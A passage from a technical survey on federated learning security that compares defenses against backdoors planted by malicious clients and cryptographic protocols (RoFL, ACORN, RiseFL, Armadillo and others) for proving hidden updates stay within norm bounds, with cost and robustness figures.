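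*Hammer and Anvil* tests defenses against backdoors planted by a much stronger attacker, who knows the rule, its settings and every honest update before sending anything. With 20 clients on CIFAR-10, one malicious client defeated a norm bound and Krum, and the backdoor worked 90% of the time against the norm bound and 97% against Krum. A median-based rule failed against two malicious clients, and the most resistant existing rule failed against four.

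This result is compatible with the tests in which one client in 40 failed to plant a backdoor under a bound, because that client had half the share, did not see the honest updates, and targeted common images. Many standard backdoor attacks add a trigger pattern to the input, which makes it rare and therefore, as the pixel-pattern experiment suggests, easier to exploit. Rules that compare clients are also vulnerable to coordinated attackers. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) presents an attack that defeats both Krum and the trimmed mean, though the attacker must control several clients and know which rule the server applies.

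*Hammer and Anvil* also proposes combining a rule on updates with a clean-up of the resulting model. The server briefly retrains the model on a small clean dataset, about 4% of the size of the full training data, to remove any weak backdoor that got past the rule. With Krum or either of two other outlier filters, the clean-up kept backdoor success between 14% and 36% even when eight of the 20 clients were malicious, but with a norm bound it failed against four. The clean-up needs only the combined model, so it is compatible with secure aggregation, but the filters that work best with it are inefficient to run on hidden updates.

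### Testing an update on other clients' data

Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *SLVR*, propose to check what an update does to the model's accuracy. Clients secret-share their updates, and a few of their own examples, among a small group of computers that run MPC. For each client $i$, these computers pick a random committee of clients and measure how much the update helps on each member's examples:

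$$s_{ij} = \text{accuracy of } w_i \text{ on } D_j \;-\; \text{accuracy of } w \text{ on } D_j,$$

where $D_j$ is the set of examples from committee member $j$. If the system allows for $c$ malicious clients, the committee has $2c + 1$ members, so most of them are honest. The computers drop the $c/2$ highest and $c/2$ lowest scores, average the rest, and leave out the $c$ clients with the lowest averages. A norm bound applies as well, because accuracy is an unreliable sign early in training. Nobody learns the scores or who failed.

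In the main comparison, 10 of 100 clients were malicious and training ran for 500 rounds. Against simple attacks, such as adding noise or reversing labels, most rules performed about equally well. The table gives the model's accuracy, in per cent, under attacks tailored to each rule.

| Rule | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
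| Norm bound set from the median | 88.3 | 70.9 | 19.8 | 21.8 |
| Norm bound set from public data | 45.4 | 58.3 | 18.9 | 12.2 |
| Distance from a reference update | 96.5 | 79.8 | 30.8 | 29.1 |
| Cosine similarity | 86.3 | 71.4 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| Accuracy on other clients' data | 97.4 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 73.3 |

The accuracy test performed best even though Choi and colleagues gave its attacker an unrealistic advantage by letting malicious committee members set their scores directly to the best or worst possible value.

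The poor results for norm bounds are more consistent with the earlier evidence than they appear, because Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that attacks on norm bounds become effective when around 10% of clients are malicious. A rough calculation shows why. Honest updates partly cancel, while an attacker's can all point the same way. In the extreme case where 90 honest updates of length 1 are all at right angles to one another, their sum has length $\sqrt{90}$, or about 9.5. Ten malicious updates at a bound of 1.5 add up to 15, while a single one would add only 1.5.

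All the attacks in this comparison aimed to lower accuracy, and the test is likely to be much weaker against backdoors on rare inputs. If no committee member has a barred 7 in their data, an update that teaches the model to misread barred 7s will not score any lower for it.

The accuracy test also takes much longer than a client's proof about its own update. With ten clients and ResNet-18, a medium-sized image model, it took 262 seconds on a simulated local network and 2,085 seconds on a slower wide-area one. With 20 clients, the wide-area time rose to 3,471 seconds, nearly an hour for one round. These timings use only ten validation examples and assume that the computers running the test are semi-honest. Much of the work could run in parallel on better hardware, however. Ranking ten clients took under three seconds on the local network because it uses one score per client rather than one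 value per parameter.

### Honest clients with unusual data

Fan and colleagues observe that an update can stand out because its sender is malicious, the computation went wrong, or the sender's data differ from everyone else's. A rule that tests only the update cannot distinguish these causes.

Choi and colleagues simulated the third cause. They had 100 clients train a model to read handwritten digits, and then, every 100 or 250 rounds, 20 clients switched to photographs of house numbers. A norm bound based on a fixed public set of handwriting rejected every update from the switched clients because those updates were much longer. The bound based on the median had similar trouble. The accuracy test adapted, but the researchers had turned off its norm bound for this experiment, so the full system might have struggled too. A larger multiple of the median would admit more updates from the switched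 clients, but it would also let attackers send equally long ones.

Part of this harm comes from rejecting long updates outright. In Lycklama and colleagues' design, an honest client shrinks a long update to fit the bound. If the bound is 3.6, an update of length 10 keeps its direction and 36% of its length, so the model still learns from it, but more slowly.

Shrinking an update doesn't help under rules based on its direction or its distance from the group. A hospital that treats mostly children may send an update that points away from the others', and Krum or a similarity threshold can exclude it in every round. The accuracy test can also exclude honest clients. It always leaves out the $c$ lowest-scoring clients, so in each round a federation that allows for ten attackers loses the ten clients whose data help the others least, even when everyone is honest.

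With rare inputs, blocking attackers conflicts directly with learning from honest clients. An honest client who teaches the model that a barred 7 is a 7 and an attacker who teaches it that a barred 7 is a 1 can send updates of the same length, and few other clients have data that could show which label is right. Telling the two apart requires testing their data, which is possible in some systems that train wholly on hidden data. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that methods that limit memorisation, such as adding noise during training, would probably make these backdoors harder to plant. Such methods would also make it harder for the model to learn the honest client's 7s.

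## Proving to a single server that a hidden update is within bounds

A norm bound protects the model only if the server can enforce it on updates it cannot read. With a single server, each client commits to its update and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the committed numbers obey the bound. RoFL, which Lycklama and colleagues built for their norm bounds, handles each entry of the update separately. Later protocols use smaller messages or less computation.

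### Sealed entries that the server can still add up

In RoFL, the client seals each entry $w$ of its update in an ElGamal commitment, which has two parts:

$$(g^{w} h^{r},\; g^{r}).$$

The first part is the Pedersen commitment described earlier, using the client's mask for that entry as the random number $r$. In the toy group modulo 23, with $g = 2$ and $h = 3$, a client whose entry is 4 and whose mask is 7 sends 9 and 13. These two numbers replace the masked entry used in ordinary secure aggregation.

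The server multiplies the first parts from all clients, which adds the exponents and gives $g^{\sum w} h^{\sum r}$. The unmasking step of secure aggregation gives it $\sum r$, so it can divide out $h^{\sum r}$ and keep $g^{\sum w}$. It then recovers $\sum w$ by computing a discrete logarithm. This is infeasible for an arbitrary exponent in a large group but easy here, because the sum fits in about 32 bits. For an update of 262,000 entries, this step took 0.39 seconds.

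Next, the client proves that each entry is in range. To show that a number lies between 0 and 255, it shows that the number consists of eight binary digits, checking that each digit is 0 or 1 with the same equation as for yes-or-no answers. A client that entered 300 would need nine digits. RoFL uses a proof system called Bulletproofs, which merges the range proofs for all $\ell$ entries of $b$ bits into a single proof of

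$$2(\log_2 b + \log_2 \ell) + 4$$

group elements. For 262,144 entries of 8 bits, this is 46 elements, or about 1.5 kB. The proof is short, but the client's work still grows with the number of digits, which here exceeds two million.

Lycklama and colleagues also tried Groth16, a general-purpose system whose proofs take only 192 bytes. On 8,192 entries, the client needed 610 seconds with Groth16 and 5.5 seconds with Bulletproofs. Groth16 also needs a trusted setup, in which everyone has to trust whoever generates the public parameters to do so honestly.

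### Why a limit on length needs a limit on each entry

For an L2 bound, the client also commits to the square of every entry. It proves that each square matches its entry, using the fact that a commitment to $w$, raised to the power $w$, is a commitment to $w^2$. The server multiplies the commitments to the squares to get a commitment to their sum, and the client proves that this sum is below $B^2$.

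The danger, as before, is wraparound. Suppose the modulus is 101 and the bound is 5. The vector (10, 1) is about twice as long as the rule allows, but its sum of squares is

$$10^2 + 1^2 = 101 \equiv 0 \pmod{101},$$

the same as for a vector of zeros. The client could prove truthfully that the sum modulo 101 is below 25, and the server would accept the update.

Limiting the size of each entry closes this gap. If no entry is larger than 5 in absolute value, two squares add up to at most 50 and cannot reach 101. In general, the sum of the squares of $\ell$ entries, each at most $B$ in absolute value, cannot wrap around a modulus $q$ as long as $\ell B^2 < q$. RoFL therefore also requires every entry to be within $B$. This does not restrict honest clients any further, because a single entry above $B$ already breaks the L2 bound. In practice, the sum stays far below the modulus. The squares of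 262,144 entries of 16 bits add up to at most $2^{50}$, while the modulus is above $2^{250}$.

### Masks that have to cancel

A client whose entries are all in range could still ruin the sum by using the wrong masks. Clients derive their masks from key exchanges and pseudorandom generators, and Lycklama and colleagues consider it too resource-intensive for each client to prove that it did this correctly. But the server only needs to check that the masks add up to the total it removes. It can do so by multiplying the second parts of the commitments, which gives $g^{\sum r}$, and comparing the result with $g$ raised to the total mask from the unmasking step.

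In the earlier example with clients A, B and C, the masks were 895, 324 and −1219, which add up to 0. If C subtracts 212 instead of 312, its mask becomes −1119 and the product is $g^{100}$ instead of $g^0$. C also cannot use one mask in the first part of its commitment and another in the second, because a separate proof shows that both parts of each commitment contain the same $r$.

The comparison shows that a client cheated but not which one, so RoFL abandons the round and starts another with different clients. A federation of phones can do this occasionally, but a federation of five hospitals has no other clients to use. A failed range proof is easier to handle because it comes from a known client. The server discards that client's update and flags the client as corrupt.

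### Checking only some of the entries

Range proofs take up most of the client's time. For a limit on individual entries, the server can ask for proofs on a random sample. It picks the sample after the commitments arrive, so the client can no longer change the entries that the server is about to check. If a fraction $p$ of the entries break the rule, $s$ random checks miss all of them with a probability of about $(1-p)^s$. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a successful attack needs at least 0.5% of the entries to be too large, and they accept a 1 in 100 million chance of missing it. This requires

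$$s = \frac{\ln 10^{-8}}{\ln 0.995} \approx 3{,}700$$

checks, or 1.4% of 262,144 entries. The required number hardly changes with the size of the model, so larger models save more. At this size, the client's time fell from 154 seconds to 9 and the server's time per client from 19 seconds to 3. The upload stayed at 51 MB because the client still has to commit to every entry.

The weak point is the 0.5%, because the same sample finds a single oversized entry only 1.4% of the time. In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to zPROBE, which also checks a random subset. They argue that an attacker can corrupt a model by changing one or a few entries by a large amount. Checking the total would not necessarily reveal this. If 48 clients take part and the honest ones barely change a parameter, one client can submit 48 times the limit for it and the total will still be one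 that 48 clients within the limit could produce. Lycklama and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such an attack, but expect it would have to be extremely sophisticated because it could use so few parameters. A defender who doubts this has to check every entry.

Sampling is unsafe for an L2 bound, so Lycklama and colleagues shorten the update instead. The clients train in a random subspace of the model, adjusting a smaller set of numbers that a fixed matrix translates into changes to all the parameters. The translation preserves the L2 norm, so the bound still applies. For an image classifier with 273,000 parameters, using 40,000 numbers cut a round from an estimated 2,250 seconds to 208, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%.

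### One commitment for the whole update

Most of RoFL's upload consists of commitments and the proofs that their two parts match, which together take nearly 200 bytes per entry. ACORN-detect, one of the protocols by Bell and colleagues, commits to the entire update with a single Pedersen commitment that uses a different base for each entry. In the toy group, 2 is a commitment to the vector (4, 1), because $2^4 \times 13^1 \times 3^7$ is 2 modulo 23. In a real group, the commitment takes 32 bytes however long the vector is.

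The client sends its masked update separately and proves that it equals the committed update plus a committed mask. To save space, the client packs about ten 16-bit entries into each 32-byte number. With three decimal digits per slot, for example, 4, 7 and 2 become 004007002. Adding packed numbers adds the entries slot by slot, but an entry of 1,500 would spill into the next slot and corrupt a different parameter. The range proof therefore prevents this overflow as well as limiting the client's influence.

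ACORN-detect proves that an entry is in range by using squares instead of binary digits. Suppose an entry $x$ must lie between 0 and 9. The product $x(9-x)$ is negative exactly when $x$ is out of range. The client shows that $4x(9-x)+1$ is the sum of three squares, which is possible for any $x$ in range because every non-negative whole number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is such a sum. For $x = 4$, this gives $81 = 8^2 + 4^2 + 1^2$. For $x = 12$, it gives −143, which can't be a sum of squares because it is negative. The client needs three extra numbers per entry however wide the range is, while in RoFL the work grows with every additional bit.

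But wraparound is a problem here too. Modulo 101, −143 counts as 59, which is $7^2 + 3^2 + 1^2$, so the 12 would pass. The client must also prove that its numbers are too small for their squares to wrap around. This requires a second range proof, but a very loose one is enough. With a modulus above $2^{250}$, the client only has to show that every number is below about $2^{123}$, and honest numbers are around $2^{16}$.

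Random projections provide this loose limit. A projection multiplies each hidden number by −1, 0 or 1 at random, with 0 coming up half the time, and adds up the results. Suppose one of the numbers, $z$, is huge. If the other results add up to something small, the total is large whenever $z$ is added or subtracted, which happens half the time. If they add up to something large, the total is large whenever $z$ is multiplied by 0, which also happens half the time. A single projection therefore gives a large total with a probability of at least one half, and the probability that none of 128 projections does is at most $2^{-128}$. This lets the client prove a fact about 128 totals rather than a million numbers.

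It also adds random noise to each total so that the totals do not reveal the update, but this makes the test imprecise. For an update of 262,144 entries, the client tests about a million numbers, and a number could exceed the intended limit by a factor of about 2.6 million and still pass. The test is therefore useless as a norm bound, but it is more than enough to rule out wraparound, because 2.6 million times $2^{16}$ is only about $2^{37}$. The three squares then enforce the exact limit.

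Finally, the client merges its hundreds of thousands of equations into one by multiplying each by a random weight and adding them up. If any equation is false, the merged one is almost certainly false too. To prove the merged equation with Bulletproofs, the client repeatedly folds the vectors to half their length, sending two group elements each time. For 262,144 entries of 16 bits, the entire upload is 841 kB, nearly all of it the masked update, compared with 524 kB for the same entries without protection.

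An L2 bound needs only four more numbers, because every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. The client proves that

$$B^2 = \|u\|_2^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2.$$

With $B = 5$ and $u = (3, -2, 1)$, the four squares must sum to $25 - 14 = 11$, which is $3^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 0^2$. With $u = (4, 4)$, they would have to sum to $25 - 32 = -7$, which is impossible because squares of integers are never negative.

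To check the masks, the server multiplies the commitments to them and divides out the total mask. If the masks add up correctly, only a power of $h$ remains, whose exponent is the sum of the clients' random numbers. The clients jointly prove that they know this exponent. Each runs the three-move proof described earlier on its own random number, all of them answer the same challenge, and the server adds up the answers. The server chooses the challenge, because the clients do not all see the same messages and so cannot derive it from a hash. The server has to commit to the challenge beforehand so that it cannot adapt it to what the clients send. As in RoFL, a failed check does not show which client cheated, and the server has to stop. The variant ACORN-robust can find and exclude cheaters, but it takes more rounds of messages.

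RoFL and ACORN-detect both claim to keep updates private even from a malicious server, but *Armadillo* disputes that anyone has proved this. The usual security proof hypothetically changes the clients' mask values after they have sent their messages, which is impossible once a client has committed to its mask. This leaves a gap in the argument for privacy, though no attack that exploits it is known.

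### A statistical test of length

*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RiseFL, a protocol that uses random projections to check the norm bound itself. Each projection is a sum of the update's entries multiplied by random weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, its square equals the squared length of the update. For the update (3, 4), whose squared length is 25, the weights (0.5, −1.2) give a projection of −3.3 and a square of 10.89, while the weights (1.1, 0.3) give 4.5 and 20.25. Individual squares vary widely, but their average over many projections settles near 25.

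With $k$ random weight vectors $a_1, \ldots, a_k$, the server accepts the update $u$ if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} \langle a_t, u\rangle^2 \;\le\; B^2\,\gamma.$$

The sum on the left, divided by $\|u\|_2^2$, follows a chi-square distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, regardless of the update's direction. Zhu and colleagues use this to set $\gamma$ high enough that an honest client whose update is within the bound fails with probability $2^{-128}$. The client needs range proofs and square proofs only for the projections (1,000 in the main timing tests), not for every entry of the update.

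Because the threshold has to be generous to honest clients, some updates that are slightly too long get through. With 1,000 projections, $\gamma$ is about 1,702, so the server in effect allows a measured length of up to $1.3B$. The formula that Zhu and colleagues give for the pass rate then implies the following:

| True length of the update | Approximate chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Up to $B$ | Practically certain |
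| $1.3B$ | 57% |
| $1.4B$ | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1.5B$ | 1 in a billion |

An attacker can therefore exceed the bound by a factor of at most about 1.5, which is small compared with the tenfold loosening that let backdoors through in tests by Lycklama and colleagues. A defender who wants a firm limit can lower $B$ by a third, though honest clients then have to shrink their updates further.

RiseFL still needs a commitment for every entry, so its uploads are longer than those of ACORN-detect. But each client uses the same random number $r$ for all its entries and secret-shares it among the other clients. This lets the server exclude clients that fail the test and still obtain the sum of the rest, provided fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

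### What the proofs cost

The figures below come from each protocol's own designers. The server's time is averaged over 500 clients for ACORN-detect and over 100 clients for RiseFL.

| Protocol and rule | Hardware | Entries | Client time | Server time per client | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, limit on every entry | Cloud machine, 16 virtual CPUs | 262,000 | 154 s | 19–20 s | 51 MB |
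| RoFL, random sample of entries | Same | 262,000 | 9 s | 3 s | 51 MB |
| RoFL, L2 bound | Same | 262,000 | 157 s | 19–20 s | 75 MB |
| ACORN-detect, limit on every entry | Laptop, one thread | 262,000 | 76 s | 0.3 s | 0.84 MB |
| RiseFL, L2 bound | Machine with a laptop processor | 100,000 | 9.3 s | 2.2 s | 3.5 MB |
| RiseFL, L2 bound | Same | 1,000,000 | 79 s | 13 s | 31 MB |

Weaker devices take longer. On a cloud machine with two virtual CPUs, RoFL's clients needed 477 seconds for the limit on every entry and 514 seconds for the L2 bound. Bell and colleagues found that a Pixel 6 Pro phone was about three times slower than their laptop, so a round would take almost four minutes on the phone.

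RoFL and ACORN-detect differ most in how long the server's work takes. Checking 500 clients would take RoFL about 2.7 hours of processing, though several machines could share the work. ACORN-detect took 143 seconds because its server verifies many clients' proofs in one combined calculation.

Zhu and colleagues report that RiseFL's clients are up to 28 times faster than ACORN's. In their test with 100,000 entries, ACORN took 261 seconds per client, and its server took 5,091 seconds for 100 clients. But Bell and colleagues measured only 36 seconds per client for a longer update of 131,000 entries, and 71 seconds on the server for 500 clients. Hardware alone is unlikely to explain the gap, and Zhu and colleagues' comparison may have omitted the combined verification. Compared with Bell and colleagues' figures for ACORN, RiseFL's clients are about three times faster at 100,000 entries, but its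 server is slower. RiseFL has a clearer advantage with long updates. ACORN-detect's clients needed 296 seconds at around a million entries, and its server ran out of memory at around half a million.

Whether these times are acceptable depends on how long the training itself takes. In tests by Bell and colleagues, the L2 proof raised a client's time per round from 21 seconds to 100 for an image model with 273,000 parameters, and from 285 seconds to 520 for a text model with 818,000 parameters, which takes much longer to train. Uploads grew by at most 5%.

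The server can also avoid part of the delay by checking one round's proofs while the clients train for the next. Lycklama and colleagues found that this made training 39% faster for their larger image model. If a proof fails, the server discards the new round and restores the earlier model. It must not unmask the new updates until the previous round's proofs have passed, because a malicious client could have corrupted the model so that honest clients' updates reveal their training data.

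*Armadillo*, a more recent design, keeps the same kind of norm proof and mainly reduces the number of message rounds from RoFL's six to three. Its server also verifies proofs together, and each additional client adds a few milliseconds to the server's work.

All these tests used models with around a million parameters or fewer, and the resources needed grow roughly in proportion to the length of the update. At the same rate, a RiseFL client would need about 22 hours and 31 GB per round for a model with a billion parameters.

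### If discrete logarithms become easy

All three protocols assume that nobody can compute discrete logarithms in the groups they use, but a large quantum computer could. The type of commitment determines what would fail first.

RoFL's ElGamal commitments would lose their secrecy if someone could compute discrete logarithms. The client in the toy example sent 9 and 13. Anyone who can solve $2^r = 13$ finds the mask 7, divides 9 by $3^7$, and reads the entry 4. The client still could not change its entry, because 13 fixes the mask and leaves only one possible entry. RiseFL has the same weakness, because its clients publish $g^r$ along with their commitments, and anyone who can compute $r$ from it can read the whole update.

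A Pedersen commitment, as used in ACORN-detect, hides the committed value no matter how much computing power an attacker has, because every possible value fits the commitment equally well. But it does not bind a client that can compute discrete logarithms. Such a client can find other values that fit the same commitment, and so commit to one update and prove the bound for another.

The proofs would become unreliable in all three protocols, since the soundness of Bulletproofs also depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. Even RoFL's server could no longer trust a range proof, although its commitments would still be binding.

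These failures differ in urgency. A false proof helps an attacker only while a server still accepts such proofs, so an operator can switch to a new system in time. However, an attacker can record messages today and recover the updates from them years later. ACORN-detect's commitments are safe from this, but its masks are not if the clients agree on them with a key exchange based on discrete logarithms.

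Lattice-based cryptography relies on a different problem, recovering a secret from many linear equations that each contain a small random error. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve it, even with a quantum computer. Bell and colleagues suggest that lattice-based proofs could also offer a better trade-off between computing time and message size. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) includes such proofs in a protocol that can also base its masking on lattice problems. The server does most of the verification.

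Lattice-based masking is not enough if the proofs still depend on discrete logarithms, and combining the two can be slow. When Bell and colleagues combined them for 65,536 entries of 16 bits, generating the proofs took 26 seconds instead of 19 because the client also had to prove that its random errors were small. Lycklama and colleagues combined lattice encryption with Bulletproofs and needed 16,896 seconds for 8,192 entries, compared with 5.5 seconds for their own design. *Armadillo* encrypts updates with a lattice scheme but relies on discrete logarithms both for its proofs and to encrypt the shares of its keys. An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms could therefore recover the keys and read the updates without breaking the lattice scheme.

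## Removing a cheating client without losing the round

RoFL and ACORN-detect cannot identify which client's mask is wrong, so a malicious client can spoil one round after another with almost no effort. If a fraction $\rho$ of all clients does this and the server picks 1,000 at random, a round succeeds with probability $(1-\rho)^{1000}$. With 0.01% of clients corrupt, 90% of rounds succeed. With 0.1% corrupt, the server needs 2.7 attempts on average for each success, and with 1% it needs about 23,000.

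*Armadillo* points out that even an honest client can make ACORN-detect abort. If a client disconnects after sending its masked update but before the joint proof about the masks, the check in the published protocol fails. Fixing this adds a round of messages.

### Why shared masks hide the culprit

When C subtracted 212 instead of 312 in the three-client example, the total was 100 too high. The error would have been the same if C had been honest and A had added 412. The server cannot tell these cases apart, because only A and C know the mask. Asking them doesn't help, since each can name whatever number makes the other look guilty.

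Individual proofs about the masks would identify the cheater, but they take too much computation, and ACORN-detect's joint proof cannot show which client cheated. A protocol that removes cheaters must therefore either avoid shared masks or make both clients who share a mask commit to it in advance.

### Clients that check one another

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has each client secret-share its whole update among all the other clients instead of masking it. Those clients then jointly test the hidden update against the validity rule, using a method designed for several servers. The rule can be any agreed condition, not only a norm bound.

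Clients can add their shares of different updates. If one client splits the value 5 into shares 8, 11 and 14, and another splits 7 into 9, 11 and 13, the sums of the shares are 17, 22 and 27. These lie on a line that starts at 12, the sum of the two values. To exclude a client, the others leave its shares out of their sums, and there is no leftover mask to repair.

But the traffic per client grows with the square of the number of clients. For 100 clients and 10,000 entries, Bell and colleagues put it at 94 MB per client, compared with 31 kB for sending the update unprotected. For 1,000 clients and 262,144 entries, they extrapolate to 240 GB. Scaling that down to five hospitals gives only about 6 MB, so the traffic is mainly a problem for large federations. The protocol also needs a public bulletin board where all clients post their messages.

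Sources disagree on how much EIFFeL guarantees. Bell and colleagues say it produces a correct sum even when a limited share of clients is malicious. *Armadillo* says the same in its table of costs, but its discussion of related work lists EIFFeL among the protocols that may have to abort.

### Neighbours that commit to their common mask

ACORN-robust, the second protocol by Bell and colleagues, keeps the shared masks but makes them checkable. Each client shares masks with a few dozen others, its neighbours. In each pair, each client chooses half of a secret seed, sends it to the other, and sends the server a commitment to it. In the toy group modulo 23, if A chooses 4 and C chooses 3, their common seed is $4 + 3 = 7$, and the server receives $2^4 = 16$ and $2^3 = 8$. The server can multiply these to get a commitment to the seed without receiving the seed itself, because $16 \times 8$ and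 $2^7$ are both 13 modulo 23.

Neighbours must then produce identical commitments to the mask they share. If the commitments differ and one partner is honest, the server can work out which one cheated from messages the clients stored earlier. But two malicious neighbours could agree on a false commitment. Clients therefore must commit to shares of their random values before they learn who their neighbours will be, and the server excludes cheaters in repeated passes. The number of passes grows logarithmically with the number of clients.

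The extra traffic is moderate when few clients cheat. For 1,000 clients and 262,144 entries, each client exchanges 1.35 MB if up to 5% of clients are malicious and up to 5% drop out, compared with 1.03 MB in ACORN-detect. If both limits rise to a third, each client exchanges 14 MB. The server must also check the commitments to the shares of every seed. With 40 neighbours per client, this takes 1.6 million elliptic-curve operations, or about 40 seconds.

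Excluding a client lets the server read that client's update, because the server has to recover all of the client's masks to remove them from the total. This does not harm honest clients if the server is semi-honest, as Bell and colleagues assume. But a malicious server could accuse an honest client in order to read its update. *Armadillo* suggests that the server attach evidence of the cheating to each accusation, which would increase traffic.

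### Short keys and a committee

*Armadillo* has each client encrypt its update under its own short key instead of using shared masks. The encryption is based on the lattice problem described earlier. It is additive, so the server can decrypt the sum of the encrypted updates with the sum of the keys, without needing any individual client's key.

A toy version works modulo 1000. Each client's key is a single number, and the two public multipliers are 37 and 91. For each entry of its update, a client multiplies its key by that entry's multiplier, then adds ten times the entry and a small random error. Client A's errors are 1 and −1, and client B's are 0 and 1.

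| | Key | Update | Sends to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | (4, 1) | (485, 101) |
| B | 30 | (7, 3) | (180, 761) |
| Sum | 42 | (11, 4) | (665, 862) |

Given the key total of 42, the server subtracts $37 \times 42$ and $91 \times 42$ from the two sums, which leaves 111 and 40 modulo 1000. Rounding to the nearest ten removes the errors, and dividing by ten gives 11 and 4. A real key has 256 numbers, while the update may have many thousands.

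The remaining task is to add up the keys, which are much shorter than the updates. Each client secret-shares its key among a committee of decryptors, a random sample of clients that serves for many rounds. If a client drops out before sending anything, the server ignores it, because nobody else's message depends on it.

A malicious client could try to make the decryptors disagree about which clients to include. Suppose there are three decryptors and any two can recover a key. A's shares are 14, 16 and 18, B's are 31, 32 and 33, and a third client, C, has the key 6 and the shares 11, 16 and 21. C sends the first decryptor the correct share and the second an invalid one. The first adds $14 + 31 + 11 = 56$. The second leaves C out and gets $16 + 32 = 48$. The line through these two sums starts at 64, which is not the sum of any set of keys, so decryption fails. If both leave C out, they get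 45 and 48, and the line starts at 42, the sum of A's and B's keys.

The decryptors therefore have to agree on whom to leave out, and they do so through the server:

1. In its only message, each client sends its encrypted update, commitments to its key and to every share, and the encrypted shares. It proves that the encryption is correct, that the update obeys the norm bound, and that the committed shares really belong to the committed key. The server discards clients whose proofs fail.
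2. Each decryptor opens its shares and compares them with the commitments. If a share does not match, it sends the server the decrypted share and a proof that it decrypted correctly.
3. The server checks the complaints and announces which clients are out. The decryptors add up the shares of the rest and send their totals.

A complaint needs a proof, so a malicious decryptor cannot frame an honest client. But complaints also reveal what was in a message, so a client working with the server could copy an honest client's encrypted shares, submit them as its own, and wait for the decryptors to complain and reveal them. To prevent this, the encryption ties every message to its sender, its recipient and the current round, so a copy is invalid and nobody has to open it.

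Malicious decryptors can still report false totals. The server corrects these by using more points than it needs to determine the curve. With the 512 decryptors used in the tests, privacy requires that no more than 75 are corrupt. Error correction requires that the number of dropouts plus twice the number of corrupt decryptors stay below 181. If 5% of all clients are corrupt and 5% drop out, a random committee would have about 26 of each, and the chance of breaking either limit is around $2^{-52}$.

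Five hospitals can't form such a committee. They could share each number of the key separately among all five, but with so few shares, error correction can keep the keys private and the sum correct against at most one corrupt hospital.

Like ACORN-robust, this protocol protects updates only from a semi-honest server. A malicious server could forward an honest client's share with the wrong commitment and learn the share from the complaint. The decryptors' keys also pose a long-term risk, because someone who later breaks into enough decryptors could decrypt messages the server has kept. Operators would have to replace the keys periodically and erase the old ones.

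### Why the number of rounds matters

In every round of messages, the server waits for a fixed time and treats any late phone as having dropped out. If 1% of 1,000 phones miss each round, about 970 are left after three rounds, 914 after nine and 878 after thirteen. A protocol that can lose up to 100 phones can therefore complete nine rounds but not thirteen. The server can wait longer so that fewer phones are late, but this lengthens every round, so it adds more delay to a protocol with many rounds.

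*Armadillo* compares the two robust protocols in a simulation with 1,000 clients, where each protocol may lose up to 10% of them in total. ACORN-robust's number of rounds varies, so the table gives the number that is enough 90% of the time.

| Protocol | Rounds | Loss allowed per round | Wait per round | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Armadillo* | 3 | 3.3% | 12 s | 36 s |
| ACORN-robust, 1% of clients corrupt | 9 | 1.1% | 22.5 s | 203 s |
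| ACORN-robust, 10% of clients corrupt | 13 | 0.8% | 25.5 s | 332 s |

With computation included, the three-round protocol took 37 to 55 seconds and ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341. These figures come from simulated networks rather than real phones. Bell and colleagues had not implemented ACORN-robust, so the designers of the three-round protocol estimated the computing time of ACORN-robust's clients by counting operations and timing each kind. They left out the server's computation, so the ACORN-robust times are lower bounds. The gap in waiting time depends less on these estimates because it follows from the number of rounds and the simulated delays. The simulation also treats all rounds alike, although the three-round protocol involves every client only in the first round and just the committee in the other two.

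The advantage would probably shrink for longer updates. The longest update in the comparison had about 16,000 entries, and a client needed 15 seconds of computation for it, roughly 1.6 times as much as in ACORN-robust. If this work grows in proportion to length, an update of 262,144 entries would take about 240 seconds, compared with about 150 in ACORN-robust. With waiting times included, the totals would be roughly 280 seconds and at least 350, so most of the advantage would be gone. Uploads would also be larger, at about 8.5 MB instead of 1.35 MB, because each encrypted entry takes up 32 bytes, while ACORN-robust packs several entries into that space. Extra rounds also matter much less for a few hospitals with reliable connections than for phones.

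### What newer committees have to be trusted with

Several protocols from 2026 further reduce the committee's work or the number of messages. *Lighthouse* (Garg, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) needs two rounds, and each client sends one message. The traffic between the server and the committee doesn't grow with the number of clients or the length of their updates. With 1,024 clients, the server sends the committee less than a hundredth as much data as in *Flamingo* or Willow, two earlier committee protocols. *Lighthouse* uses threshold encryption, so a set number of committee members must cooperate to decrypt. It therefore relies on fewer than that number colluding with the server and at least that number responding.

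In *DisAgg*, each client secret-shares its update among a small committee of other clients, who return partial sums to the server. This requires more trust in the committee than sharing keys does, because enough colluding members could reconstruct an update on their own, whereas members holding only key shares would also need the encrypted update from the server. The members also have to handle vectors as long as the model.

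The committee in Willow checks that the server aggregated correctly. This check requires no private information, so more kinds of organisations can serve on the committee and a corrupt member has no secrets from this task to leak, but the committee must not approve a false aggregation. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the check to a proof of under 60 kB that takes less than a second to verify, even for eight million clients. It also identifies a gap in Willow's security proof. Closing the gap requires a stronger kind of zero-knowledge proof from clients, which prevents an attacker from turning an honest client's encrypted message into a related one of its own.

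Needing fewer messages does not make a protocol robust. *NFSA* (Zhou, 2026) also needs only one message from each client and one from each committee member, but it assumes that everyone is semi-honest, so a member who returns a false value can corrupt the sum. Zhou concedes that the earlier protocol by Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou does better against malicious parties because it verifies the masks and the shares. But that protocol offers only security with abort, so a cheater may still force the server to abandon the round.

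## Dividing the check between two or more servers

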